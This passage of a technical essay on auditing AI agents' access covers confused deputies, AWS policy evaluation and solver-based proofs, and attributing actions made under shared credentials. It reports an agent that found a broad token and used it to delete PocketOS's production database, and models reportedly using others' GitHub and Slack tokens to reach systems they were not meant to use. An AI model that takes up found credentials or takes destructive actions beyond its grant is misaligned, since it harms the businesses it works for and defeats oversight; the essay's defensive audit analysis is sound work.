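A change to a rule may not be enforced immediately. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that some services check a signed token using the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer each time. If the issuer revokes the token, such a service keeps accepting it until it expires. Where a central store sends copies of its policies to several servers, a change takes effect on each server when that server next refreshes its copy. An auditor could therefore read the central record for 02:30 correctly and still be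 wrong about what a particular server allowed at that time.

Step 4 is partly a matter of principle and partly a matter of habit. An audit log records requests, and a readable file that sits unused in a bucket for a month generates none, so a service cannot log availability the way it logs use. It can log the events that create availability, such as an administrator adding a grant or attaching a role to a machine, and cloud services often do. But when a developer saves a token in a project file, the computer treats it like any other saved file. When someone pastes their own token into an agent's prompt, the agent gains everything that person may do, although no rule has changed. Environment variables are even harder to audit, because a program reads its own from memory without sending a request to any other program, so even their use may produce nothing to log.

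A company could partly make up for this by taking inventories, such as nightly scans of its disks for strings that look like keys. These scans cost money, produce false alarms, and create a sensitive list that the company then has to protect.

Step 5 doesn't strictly follow from the others, because it also assumes that nobody has gathered the pieces together, an assumption about how organisations behave. An operator who starts an agent in an empty container (an isolated environment with its own files) with one folder, one narrow credential and no other network access could write a list of what is available to it in an afternoon and keep that list. For an agent on a developer's laptop, with a logged-in browser and several years of old projects, the same list would take far longer and might be out of date the next day. Zagidulin and Caballero add that agents sometimes exist for only a few seconds,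 so an agent may be gone before anyone starts the list.

### A permitted action by the right program

Even a company with a complete list and a complete log could be unable to say whose access a particular action was supposed to rely on. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, from about 1977, in which a program at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, overwrote the company's billing records.

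Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file there called STAT, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler requested access to the file, the operating system checked that the compiler's licence allowed it to write there and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

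Hardy finds no easy answer to who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the licence. Having the compiler refuse file names in SYSX would not work, because someone with proper access to that directory might have a good reason to send output there. Banning the name BILL would protect that file but leave other sensitive files exposed.

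Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's access for writing the customer's output and Tymshare's access for writing the statistics. When it requested a file, it had no way to specify which access to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Hardy doesn't discuss logs, but a log would have correctly recorded that the compiler opened BILL for writing and that its licence allowed this. If the log also named the customer, an auditor would have a suspect, but apart from the name, the entry would look the same for a billing clerk who had sent output to that file on purpose. The compiler's request to open the file didn't specify whose access to use, so the operating system could not have recorded it.

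Giving the compiler less access helps only up to a point. If the licence had covered only STAT, the bills would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version in which the compiler needs to write to the billing file to do its normal work. In that version, the compiler has only the access it should have, but it still does the damage because it uses that access for the wrong purpose.

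Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of access. According to Hardy, some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of access had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, until the last version he wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to prefer capability tokens, which a later section covers. With these, the customer would hand over access to the output file along with its name.

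The small company's ticket agent is also a deputy. Suppose a customer files a ticket asking for a new email address on account 1182, which belongs to somebody else, and the agent makes the change. As at Tymshare, the customer chose which record to change, and the agent used the company's access to change it. The log shows a permitted write by the service account.

An agent is probably harder to fix than the compiler was. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could mark each request once the system gave them a way to. A language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's message as one run of text. Semgrep notes that agents connected to several tool servers have no way to mark a request as coming from an email and therefore limited to the email tools.

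Requiring a program to choose which key to use does not solve the problem by itself. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key it has until one works can still become a confused deputy, because it no longer tracks what each key was for. Coding agents do something very similar when their own token fails and they look for another.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a system free from confused deputy attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence something it should not. An auditor would need to trace this kind of influence. For the change to account 1182, that would require evidence connecting the agent's choice of record to the text of the ticket, and the database's log does not contain that evidence.

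### What PocketOS could have known about its token

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026, described in the first section, is a documented case of an agent using a credential it found. The main facts are fairly secure because two parties with opposed interests agree on them. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blames Railway for much of what happened, while Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. Both report that the agent used a token it had found to delete a production volume (the storage that held the database), and that Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) carried out the request at once.

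Only Crane has described how the agent came to search for a token. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). However, Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests of the model. The American Bazaar reports that the model used a GitHub token that was not its own in one case, and a Slack token from its environment in another, to reach systems it was not meant to use.

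Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists three kinds: an account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be confined to one environment, such as staging. A separate login scheme, designed for third-party apps, has finer permissions. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab maintains that the right scope existed but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick.

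Each of them seems partly right. Contrary to what Crane wrote, Railway's three kinds of token did differ in how much of the account they covered. But Abdelwahab describes none that is limited to one type of operation, such as managing domains. PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live service. A project token confined to the live environment would have allowed that and protected PocketOS's other projects, but on Abdelwahab's description it might well have been able to delete the live database too.

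Crane could have learned beforehand that the token covered the whole account, either by reading about the token types or by using it for a harmless request, such as listing projects unrelated to the domains. Testing whether it could delete a volume would have been harder, because a successful test would have deleted one. He could have read in Railway's documentation, which he quotes, that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He also writes that Railway's users had been asking for narrower tokens for years, so some customers evidently knew there was a problem.

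Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Somebody who had only used the dashboard had good reason to think that an accidental deletion was recoverable.

The agent may have been no better informed. In the explanation Crane published, it claims to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but neither company's account suggests that the agent had checked.

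On 23 April, the day before, the information an auditor would have wanted was split between two companies. Railway's systems recorded the token's scope, but Railway could not see that one of PocketOS's project files contained a copy of the token. PocketOS had the file but was wrong about the scope. Neither company knew enough to write "an agent working on staging can delete the live database". PocketOS was better placed to find this out, since it could have searched its own machines for tokens and then looked up what each one allowed.

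Railway has since changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours there too. An auditor who tested an identical token in May would find that a volume it deleted could be restored, and would be wrong to assume the same was true in April. The token would have the same scope, but Railway would handle the request differently.

### Policies that a computer can read

This may sound too pessimistic, because access policies are written for computers to evaluate. Cedar, for example, is a language for writing such policies, and AuthZEN is a standard way for one system to query another about whether to allow a request. If a program can decide on each request as it arrives, it should also be able to check every possible request and list the ones it would allow. On this view, the only reason nobody has the list is that nobody has asked for it.

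This is largely correct for a single policy store, and it is a weakness in step 5. A program given a principal, a set of objects and a saved copy of the policies can work out permissions that nobody ever used, which no audit log can show. The next section describes how to do this for a moment in the past. A company that keeps such copies is much better placed than one that has only its logs.

The calculation has to start from a principal, though, and a policy doesn't show which principals a given agent could have acted as. Given a perfect statement of Railway's rules, a program could have confirmed that PocketOS's token allowed its holder to delete the volume, but only if someone had thought to check that token in connection with that agent. Tymshare's rule clearly let the compiler write to any file in SYSX. A program that read the rule would have listed BILL among those files, but the list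 wouldn't have shown that a customer might choose which file the compiler wrote to.

A related criticism from Zagidulin and Caballero is that Cedar and AuthZEN still rely on identity and so remain open to confused deputies. They favour grants that carry the permitted action and the object together, and they have an interest in that approach succeeding. Even an auditor who accepts identity-based policies also needs to search everything the agent could read for strings that work as credentials before the list is complete.

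## Reconstructing the permissions in force at a past moment

An auditor is most likely to get a complete answer within a single cloud account, because customers write their policies there in a formal language, and the provider applies published rules to every request and can keep a history of the policies. Suppose the small company keeps its two tables and its bucket with Amazon Web Services (AWS), and only AWS policies control access to them. In AWS terms, the shared service account is a role, a principal that programs assume to receive temporary credentials. The period during which those credentials work is called a session. The auditor wants to know what this role could do at 02:30 on the night of the 40 changes.

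### How AWS combines its policies

Six kinds of policy can affect one request. Any of them can contain an explicit denial, but only two can grant access.

| Policy | Where it applies | What an "allow" in it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Grants access |
| Resource policy | One resource, such as a bucket | Grants access to the principals it names |
| Service control policy | Principals in an organisation's accounts | Sets a limit |
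| Resource control policy | Resources in an organisation's accounts | Sets a limit |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Sets a limit |
| Session policy | One session | Sets a limit |

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user, which has full access. According to its guide to the evaluation logic (AWS, 2025), the system first looks for an explicit denial in any of the policies and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise, both of the organisation's limits must allow the operation. For most resources, either an identity policy or a resource policy must then grant it. Any boundary or session policy usually has to allow the operation too.

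Effective permissions are the permissions left once AWS has combined all these policies. For a role that uses a resource in its own account, the rules amount to

$$E = \Bigl(\bigl[(I \cup R) \cap B \cap S\bigr] \cup R'\Bigr) \cap O \setminus D.$$

$I$ is what the identity policies allow, and $R$ is what resource policies grant to the role. $B$ is what the boundary allows and $S$ is what the session policy allows, and either one is everything if the company hasn't set that policy. $O$ is what both organisation limits allow, and $D$ is everything that any policy explicitly denies. $R'$ contains grants that a resource policy makes directly to one session of the role. If the resource has no policy, $R$ and $R'$ are empty and the grants and limits intersect, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes.

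$R'$ is easy to overlook. Suppose a role's boundary leaves out a bucket, but the bucket's own policy grants access to a named session of that role. The session can still use the bucket unless the organisation's limits or an explicit denial prevent it. An auditor who read only the boundary would wrongly conclude that the session could not use the bucket.

### The procedure

The audit has five steps:

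1. Fix the period and convert every timestamp to one time zone.
2. Recover each policy that was in force at any point in that period.
3. List the identities that the agent could use at the start.
4. Work out the effective permissions of each identity.
5. Add every role that those identities could assume, and repeat step 4 for the new roles until no more appear.

Recovering the policies usually takes the most work. AWS Config makes this much easier by recording how a customer's resources were set up over time. Customers can look up the policy that a user, group or role had at any time when recording was on. AWS gives the example of checking whether a user named John Doe could change network settings on 1 January 2015. The command documented in AWS's *GetResourceConfigHistory* returns each recorded state of a resource between two times. Customers can set Config to keep the records for anywhere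 from 30 days to seven years.

Config can record resources such as roles, bucket policies, tables, build projects and stored secrets. It cannot record the organisation's service control and resource control policies, or session policies. A program supplies its session policy when it requests temporary credentials, and the policy never becomes part of the role's configuration. An auditor needs other sources for all three kinds of policy. The capture time on each Config record may also be somewhat later than the change itself.

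A company that never switched on Config may still have old versions of its managed policies, which are stand-alone policies that can be attached to several identities. AWS keeps up to five versions of each, and an administrator must delete one before adding a sixth. The date on a version may not be the date it took effect, because a version applies only while it is the default, according to AWS's *CreatePolicyVersion*. A version created in March may have become the default on the night of the incident, and rolling back a change makes an older version the default again. The auditor also has to confirm that the policy was attached to the role that night.

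Many policies at step 4 contain conditions, such as a rule that requests must come from the company's own network. The recorded requests show which conditions the agent met, but the auditor also has to work out which others it could have met, including by sending requests from another machine it could reach.

### A right that disappeared the next morning

The agents' role gets its permissions from one managed policy. Throughout the night, version 4 was the default. It allowed every operation on both tables and read access to files in the bucket. The role's boundary allowed reading and writing rows and files but not deleting whole tables. The organisation's limits allowed all of this. There were no explicit denials or resource policies, and no agent had a session policy.

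At 09:10 an engineer notices the 40 changes, creates version 5, and makes it the default. Under version 5, the role may only read the customers table. The auditor starts work at 14:00.

| Operation | Version 4 | Boundary | Effective at 02:30? | Effective at 14:00? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write rows in customers | Allows | Allows | Yes | No |
| Delete the customers table | Allows | Does not allow | No | No |
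| Read the bucket | Allows | Allows | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the bucket | Does not allow | Allows | No | No |

An auditor who looks only at the policy in force at 14:00 will report that the role could not write to the customers table. In this case, the log reveals the error with 40 successful writes by that role. Even then, an auditor who trusted the current policy might look for a flaw in AWS or a second stolen credential to explain the writes.

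If no agent had changed a customer record that night, nothing in the log would contradict the 14:00 policy. The error is therefore most likely to go undetected when it concerns a permission that nobody used.

Cutting off access quickly is part of responding to an incident, so the engineer did nothing wrong, but the company should save a copy of its policies first. The edit may also have changed more than the engineer intended, because a change to a managed policy affects every identity that has it, according to AWS's *Choose between managed policies and inline policies*. If the company's bookkeeping role used the same policy, its current permissions also no longer show what it could do before the edit.

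### Following one role to the next

Suppose the company had also created a role called `export` for a job it later abandoned, and never removed the agents' right to assume it. `export` has no access to data itself, but it can assume a third role, `archive`, which can read old copies of the customers table. An auditor who checked only the agents' own role would miss that any of the four agents could have read those copies by assuming `export` and then `archive`.

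Every role has a trust policy, a resource policy that states who may assume the role. AWS applies a stricter rule to trust policies than to other resource policies. The trust policy must explicitly allow the caller, even if the caller's own policies already grant permission. The auditor can therefore treat "assume `archive`" as one more operation to evaluate. An agent that assumes a new role can keep its earlier credentials, so its permissions are the union of what all the roles allow. This is the closure calculation from the section on permission and authority, applied to identities instead of effects.

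If an administrator removed the agents' role from the trust policy of `export` at 02:00, an agent that had assumed `export` at 01:45 might still have had a working session at 02:30. The auditor should therefore check trust policies from the moment in question back through at least the length of the longest session the company allows.

The build job runs under its own role, whose trust policy names only the build service. No chain of roles leads to it from the agents' role, so the procedure correctly finds no permission to change the live site. The agents can still change the site through the deployment key, and the auditor has to add that route by hand.

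### What a logic solver can prove

Evaluating a request shows whether AWS would have allowed that request. Auditors usually need to know whether any request could have had a certain effect, and they cannot try them all because policies refer to file name patterns, network address ranges and other conditions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool AWS built for this purpose. Zelkova turns policies into logical formulas and gives them to SMT solvers, programs that either find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

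Their example is a university folder that holds an exam and its answers. Policy $X$ lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy $Y$ lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. With $p$ for the principal, $a$ for the action and $r$ for the resource, Zelkova represents $Y$ as

$$\bigl(a = \text{read} \wedge r \in \text{folder}\bigr) \wedge \neg\bigl(a = \text{read} \wedge p = \text{students} \wedge r = \text{answers}\bigr).$$

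To compare the policies, the solver searches for a request that $X$ allows and $Y$ does not. It finds none, which proves that $Y$ allows everything $X$ does. It then searches for a request that $Y$ allows and $X$ does not, and finds one because $Y$ lets any member of the public read the answers. Whoever wrote $Y$ was presumably thinking only about students.

An auditor can write a claim about access as a policy and check it in the same way. To test whether the agents' role could not write to the customers table, the auditor writes a policy that allows every request except writes to that table by that role. The claim is true if the policy in force allows nothing that the auditor's policy forbids. Version 5 passes this test and version 4 fails. The result covers every combination of time, network address and other conditions that the policy language can express.

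Solvers also find things that people miss when reading policies. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that are identical except that one has the prefix `ForAllValues` on a condition about the source of messages. With the prefix, a request that gives no source satisfies the condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

In the worst case these questions are extremely hard to answer, but Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" when it times out or the policy contains something it can't handle. An auditor looking for an upper bound has to count "unknown" as possible access.

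Zelkova analyzes policies one at a time, and combining its results is not enough to get the right answer for several policies together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a role named Ace in one account and a bucket of photos in another. If the bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account but Ace has no policy of its own, AWS denies the request. If Ace also has an identity policy that lets it read the bucket, AWS allows the request, because Ace's account has passed on the access it received. In both cases, Zelkova reports that the bucket's policy does not allow Ace, since the policy names only the account. A rule that required both policies to allow the request would therefore wrongly rule out Ace's access in the second case.

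Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole engine, including the way accounts pass on access to their users and roles. Leaving aside explicit denials, AWS allows a request between accounts if

$$\text{trusted} \wedge (\text{trusting} \vee \text{delegated}).$$

"Trusted" means Ace's own policy allows the request. "Trusting" means the bucket's policy allows Ace by name, and "delegated" means the bucket's policy allows Ace's account.

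They tested the model on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and it agreed with AWS's engine on every one. A second program, which they wrote from AWS's public documentation, missed two edge cases. AWS has since corrected the documentation, but before then an auditor who followed it exactly could have reached the wrong answer in those cases.

The tests are good evidence that the model is right, but they are not independent, because AWS staff ran them against code that outsiders cannot inspect. They also focused on how policies combine and relied on Zelkova to interpret each policy. Customers can build their own analysis. The software company Stedi built a system, based on Microsoft's Z3 solver, that encodes the meaning of AWS policies (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*). A system like this could analyse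 policies recovered from last month as easily as current ones, though its builders would have to rely on the public documentation.

### What AWS's current tools add

AWS customers can use some of this analysis through IAM Access Analyzer, which has long reported when a resource policy gives outsiders access. In June 2025, AWS added findings about access from inside an organisation, which it presents as an aid to access audits (AWS, 2025). The customer selects important resources, such as storage buckets and databases, and the analyzer reports which users and roles can reach them.

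According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the internal analysis covers identity policies, resource policies, permissions boundaries and both kinds of organisation limit. The list doesn't include session policies, so a finding may overstate what one session could do. For external access, the analyzer doesn't check whether anyone used the access, and in rare cases where it can't tell whether a policy grants access, it reports that the policy does. These errors overstate access, which is safer for an auditor who wants an upper bound.

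However, the findings describe current access. If the company had selected the customers table before the incident, it would have a finding that named the agents' role. The analyzer would have marked that finding "Resolved" after the engineer's edit, and it would be useful evidence that the access had existed. If the company had switched the analyzer on at 14:00, it would not report the write access. Because internal scans run daily, they might miss a grant that an administrator added at 01:00 and removed at 04:00.

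AWS also keeps last-accessed data, which shows when a user, role, password or key was last active and when a role last used particular services and operations. The analyzer uses this data to flag permissions that nobody has used for a chosen number of days.

Last-accessed data can help an auditor rule out some actions. If the agents' role last read from the bucket in March, no agent could have used that role to take the deployment key on the night of the incident, and replacing the key would be less urgent. The auditor would first need to confirm that AWS tracks that kind of read. Each later use replaces the earlier date, so if the role read from the bucket at noon today, the auditor cannot tell from this data whether it also did so last night. The auditor also cannot tell which of the four agents used the role, because they share it.

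Companies tend to use this kind of data to remove unused permissions, which is sensible but creates more ways to mistake which permissions applied on a given date. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal on Cloudflare's blog for controlling agents' access, Silverlock wants companies to review grants that have gone unused over many successful runs. He warns that a seemingly unnecessary permission may exist for a rare recovery task. He would also apply any change only to future tasks, so that the permissions of a task already running would not widen halfway through.

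### What the provider's policies leave out

Even if PocketOS had followed this procedure perfectly, it would have learned nothing about the token that deleted its database, because the token was Railway's and AWS has no record of what another company's token allows. Remote tool servers raise the same problem because, as Silverlock points out, they have their own access to other systems, which the controls on the calling agent don't cover.

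Many companies also run databases with their own users and grants. AWS policies control who may delete or resize such a database, but the database's grants control who may change a row. The superuser login that Kaya and colleagues planted in an application table would not appear in any AWS policy. To find out what such a login allowed on a given date, an auditor would need a history of the database's grants, which the company may not have kept. The auditor would also need a history of permissions in any support software that controls who may issue refunds.

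Deleted resources are less of a problem if Config was recording them, since AWS lets customers include them when they search the history. If an administrator deleted the `export` role after the incident, its old policies should still be in that history. A deleted bucket is harder, because Config records the bucket's settings but not the files in it.

Some changes never enter the history. When AWS first let customers record users, roles and their policies in Config, the recording was off by default, and the company being audited may never have turned it on. How much a gap matters depends on which policy is missing. Organisation limits, boundaries, session policies and explicit denials can only take permissions away. An auditor who can't recover them can leave them out of the formula, and the resulting list of permissions will be too long but still a valid upper bound. Leaving out an identity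 policy or a resource policy could make the list too short, so the auditor should evaluate every version that might have been in force and report the union of the results.

Even a complete permissions history would not show the deployment key, because somebody saved it as an ordinary file in the bucket. If the company had kept it in AWS Secrets Manager, the auditor could have worked out who could read it. Instead, the auditor has to search the bucket's contents as they were at 02:30, and the engineer who cleaned up the permissions at 09:10 may have deleted the key too.

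## Shared and borrowed credentials: which agent acted

The procedure in the previous section shows what the company's shared role could do at 02:30, which is the same for all four agents. It doesn't show which agent made the 40 changes. Establishing which agent, run or person caused a recorded action is called attribution, and how hard it is depends mostly on whose credential the agent used.

### Three ways for an agent to log in

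When several agents share one service account, as they do at the small company, it is at least obvious that someone still has to find out which agent was using it.

An agent may instead use a person's credential. Suppose Dana, the company's bookkeeper, runs the billing agent on her laptop under her own login. The changes she typed and the changes the agent made while she slept all appear in the log under her name. AWS warns in a security blog post about agents that developers choose a coding assistant's credentials, and often pick their own administrator login or a shared development role. For an auditor, a borrowed personal login is arguably worse than a shared account, because a person's name in the log seems to show who acted.

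An agent may also have its own credential that names the person it acts for. A log entry can then show that the billing agent changed a record on Dana's behalf. This works only if the issuer puts both names in the credential and the service copies both into the entry.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives some idea of how common these arrangements are. It reports on an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit organisation, which collected 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action.

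| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one. The 43% is the share of organisations that use shared accounts for at least some agents, and the share of agents on such accounts could be much smaller or larger. Only 11% of respondents named a shared account when asked, in a different question, what typically determines an agent's access.

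In this survey, 32% of respondents could distinguish the actions of agents and people "very clearly", according to Baron. The survey's best-known figure is the other 68%, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) uses for its headline. The headline overstates the result, because the 68% would include anyone who could distinguish them fairly well. 69% of respondents also agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. Even if the sample of 228 were random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The question was also about telling agents from people, whereas the small company needs to tell one agent from another.

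An earlier survey by the Alliance, commissioned by Strata Identity in September and October 2025, used a stricter test. Strata Identity (2026) reports that only 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, and that 21% kept a real-time inventory of active agents. The two surveys are decent evidence that sharing is widespread, but their exact percentages deserve less weight because both sponsors sell identity software as a remedy for the problem the surveys describe.

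### Narrowing down who made the 40 changes

If an auditor has only the account's name, any of the four agents could have made each change. A single agent may have made none of the 40 changes or all of them, and there are $\binom{43}{3} = 12{,}341$ possible combinations of how many changes each agent made. This assumes that nobody else had the account's secret.

Further evidence narrows the answer by ruling agents out, one change at a time. For each change $r$, write $C(r)$ for the set of agents that could still have made it. If $n_i$ is the number of changes that agent $i$ made, then

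$$\bigl|\{r : C(r) = \{i\}\}\bigr| \;\le\; n_i \;\le\; \bigl|\{r : i \in C(r)\}\bigr|.$$

The left-hand side is the number of changes that only agent $i$ could have made, and the right-hand side is the number that it could have made. The table shows how five kinds of evidence might change these limits at the small company.

| Evidence added | Ticket | Billing | Report | Release | Possible divisions |
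|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account name only | 0–40 | 0–40 | 0–40 | 0–40 | 12,341 |
| Network address | 0–30 | 0–30 | 0–10 | 0–10 | 341 |
| Process | 0–6 | 24–30 | 0–10 | 0–10 | 77 |
| Session name and key | 0–6 | 24–30 | 7 or 10 | 0 or 3 | 14 |
| Request identifier | 0–2 | 28–30 | 7 or 10 | 0 or 3 | 6 |
| Timing | 0–2 | 28–30 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Entries in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, usually include the network address that a request came from. Suppose the ticket and billing agents run on one machine and the report and release agents on another. If 30 changes came from the first machine and 10 from the second, the most changes each agent could have made falls to 30 for the ticket and billing agents and 10 for the report and release agents. The address wouldn't distinguish the machines if both reached AWS through a gateway that gave them the same address. It would also mislead an auditor if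 an agent could run commands on the other machine. An address that belongs to neither machine would suggest that an outsider had the secret.

AWS can't detect which process on a machine sent a request, so that evidence has to come from the machine. Suppose the first machine recorded which processes had a connection to AWS open at each moment, and the records show that only the billing agent's process had one during 24 of the machine's 30 changes, while the ticket agent's process also had one during the other 6. Such records don't help if one process runs both agents, and they can mislead if an agent starts a helper program that keeps running after the agent stops. Often nobody has turned this recording on, as on the second machine.

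When a program assumes a role, it gives the session a name. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that the log includes this name in the identifier of whoever made the request. On the second machine, 7 of the 10 changes came from a session called `report-agent`. The other 3 came from a session called `default`, a name that both agents sometimes use. CloudTrail also normally records an ID for the temporary key that signed each request. That ID is the same for all 3 changes, so they belong to one session, and the release agent probably made all of them or none. However, the program assuming the role usually chooses the session name, so an agent could start a session under another agent's name. It could also use temporary credentials that another agent had left on disk.

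Many services give each request an identifier and return it with the reply. If the agent's software saves the identifier, an auditor can match a log entry to a single tool call. Suppose the billing agent's transcript contains the identifiers of 4 of the 6 doubtful changes on the first machine. Then the billing agent made those 4, provided the transcript is genuine, which is discussed in the next section. The other 2 identifiers appear in neither agent's transcript, but this is weak evidence that neither agent made those changes, because the software may have discarded the identifiers.

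The report agent must have made the 3 changes in the `default` session, because they came at 02:10 and the company's scheduler didn't start the release agent until 02:30. This assumes that the clocks agree and that no earlier run of the release agent was still working in the background. Timing can't be used to tell the ticket and billing agents apart, because both run all night.

The company now knows that the report agent, whose job is only to read, changed 10 customer records. It doesn't know whether the ticket agent changed two, one or none. Even two changes could matter, because one of them could be the email address on account 1182.

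The other 160 requests need the same treatment. If one of them read the deployment key, the company will want to know which agent made it, and totals can't show that. The company has to work out which agents could have made that particular request, and there may be two no matter how well it has accounted for the rest.

### What else sharing does

A shared account needs every permission that any of its users needs, and each user then has them all. If $N_i$ is what agent $i$ needs, the account's permissions $P$ must satisfy

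$$P \supseteq \bigcup_i N_i,$$

and agent $i$ has $P \setminus N_i$ for no reason connected with its own work.

At the small company, the ticket agent needs to read and write tickets, and the billing agent needs to read and write customers. The report agent needs to read both tables, and the release agent needs to read the bucket. These seven needs cover exactly the five permissions of the account the agents share. A review for unused permissions would find nothing to remove, since some agent uses each of them. Yet each agent has all five, so the four agents have 20 permissions between them, 13 more than they need. The report agent was able to change 10 customer records only because the billing agent needs to change customer records.

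Excess permissions on a shared account tend to grow. If a fifth agent joins the account and needs to delete rows, all five agents can then delete rows. If the company later retires that agent, somebody has to establish that no other agent relies on the permission before it can be removed, and the log doesn't show which agents use it. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but only 21% agreed strongly, and the survey didn't measure agents' actual permissions.

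Sharing an account also makes it hard to stop one agent without stopping the others. If the company disables the account because it suspects the report agent, the billing and ticket agents stop too. Replacing the secret has the same effect once the current sessions expire. The company may reasonably hesitate to halt customer support over a suspicion, and while it does, the report agent keeps its access.

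The alternative is to shut down the agent's process or machine, and 42% of Baron's respondents said they terminate the environment an agent runs in. Baron calls such measures blunt because they leave the underlying permissions unchanged. With a shared account, though, stopping a process is more selective than disabling the identity, because it can stop one agent and leave the others running. But stopping the process doesn't revoke copies of the secret that the agent has saved or passed on. In the July 2026 intrusion, covered in a later section, agents shared a credential for a package service.

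### Giving each agent its own identity

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own workload identity instead of a shared credential. A workload identity identifies one program or service, as a login identifies one person. On AWS, the company could create a separate role for each of the four agents, with only the permissions that agent needs, and let only that agent's environment assume it. AWS advises creating roles specifically for agents, with narrower permissions than the equivalent roles for people.

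If each of the four agents had its own role, the role in each log entry would show which agent acted, and most of the investigation above would be unnecessary. The report agent's role would have no permission to write to the customers table, so AWS would have refused its 10 changes. The company could also have disabled that role in the morning and left the other three agents running.

Separate roles take work to set up. When Baron asked how long it takes to implement and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 23% of respondents said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days, 7% said longer and 32% didn't know. Baron suggests this effort may explain why teams fall back on shared accounts, which seems plausible, although the survey didn't test it.

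Giving an agent its own role identifies the agent, but not which run acted. AWS's hosting service for agents, for example, gives each agent an execution role whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. If the billing agent handles 50 customers in one night through 50 separate runs, all of them may appear under one role. The role also doesn't show who asked for a change. And if two agents still run on one machine under the same user account, one may be able to read the other's credentials and act under its name, so that the log would name the wrong agent.

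### Session tags and source identity

AWS has three labels that can distinguish users of the same role: the session name, session tags and the source identity. A program can set all three when it assumes the role. Session tags are key-value pairs such as `agent = billing`, and a session can have up to 50. The source identity is a single string that identifies whoever was originally behind the session. The three labels behave differently when an agent uses one role to assume another.

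| Label | Where an auditor finds it | What happens when the agent assumes another role |
|---|---|---|
| Session name | In the identifier of whoever made each request | The caller gives the new session a name |
| Session tags | In the record of the role being assumed, and in later entries only if the customer has set this up | AWS drops them unless the caller marked them as transitive |
| Source identity | In the record of the role being assumed and in later requests | It stays the same, and the agent can't change it |

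Source identity is the most useful of the three for tracing a chain of roles. An agent that moves from the shared role to `export` and then to `archive`, the two forgotten roles in the previous section, could give itself a harmless-looking session name at each step. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that the source identity persists through such a chain, and that AWS denies any attempt to change it when assuming the next role.

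Passing a source identity along also requires permission in the policies of both the agent's current role and the role it is assuming. If the company had started using source identities without updating the trust policy of `export`, it would have accidentally cut off the agent's existing route to that role, because AWS would have refused the agent's request to assume it.

Labels also help with the two side effects of sharing credentials. A policy can allow writes to the customers table only in sessions tagged `agent = billing`, which removes the report agent's excess permission. Another policy can deny every request from sessions tagged `agent = report`, which stops that agent without affecting the others.

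All of this relies on the labels being true. AWS does not control the value of a source identity and leaves customers to ensure that nobody can supply a false one. One of its sample policies lets a user assume a role only if the source identity matches the user's own name, which works because AWS has already authenticated the user. The company's four agents all log in with the same secret, so AWS can check that the value is one of four permitted names but not that it is the right one. A source identity can carry an agent's name through a chain of roles only after someone has established which agent is acting.

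The company could do this with a small launcher program that the agents can't modify. Only the launcher would have the account's secret. It would assume the role once for each agent, attach the right label and give the agent only the temporary credentials. The auditor would then have to trust the launcher and check that no agent could read another's credentials.

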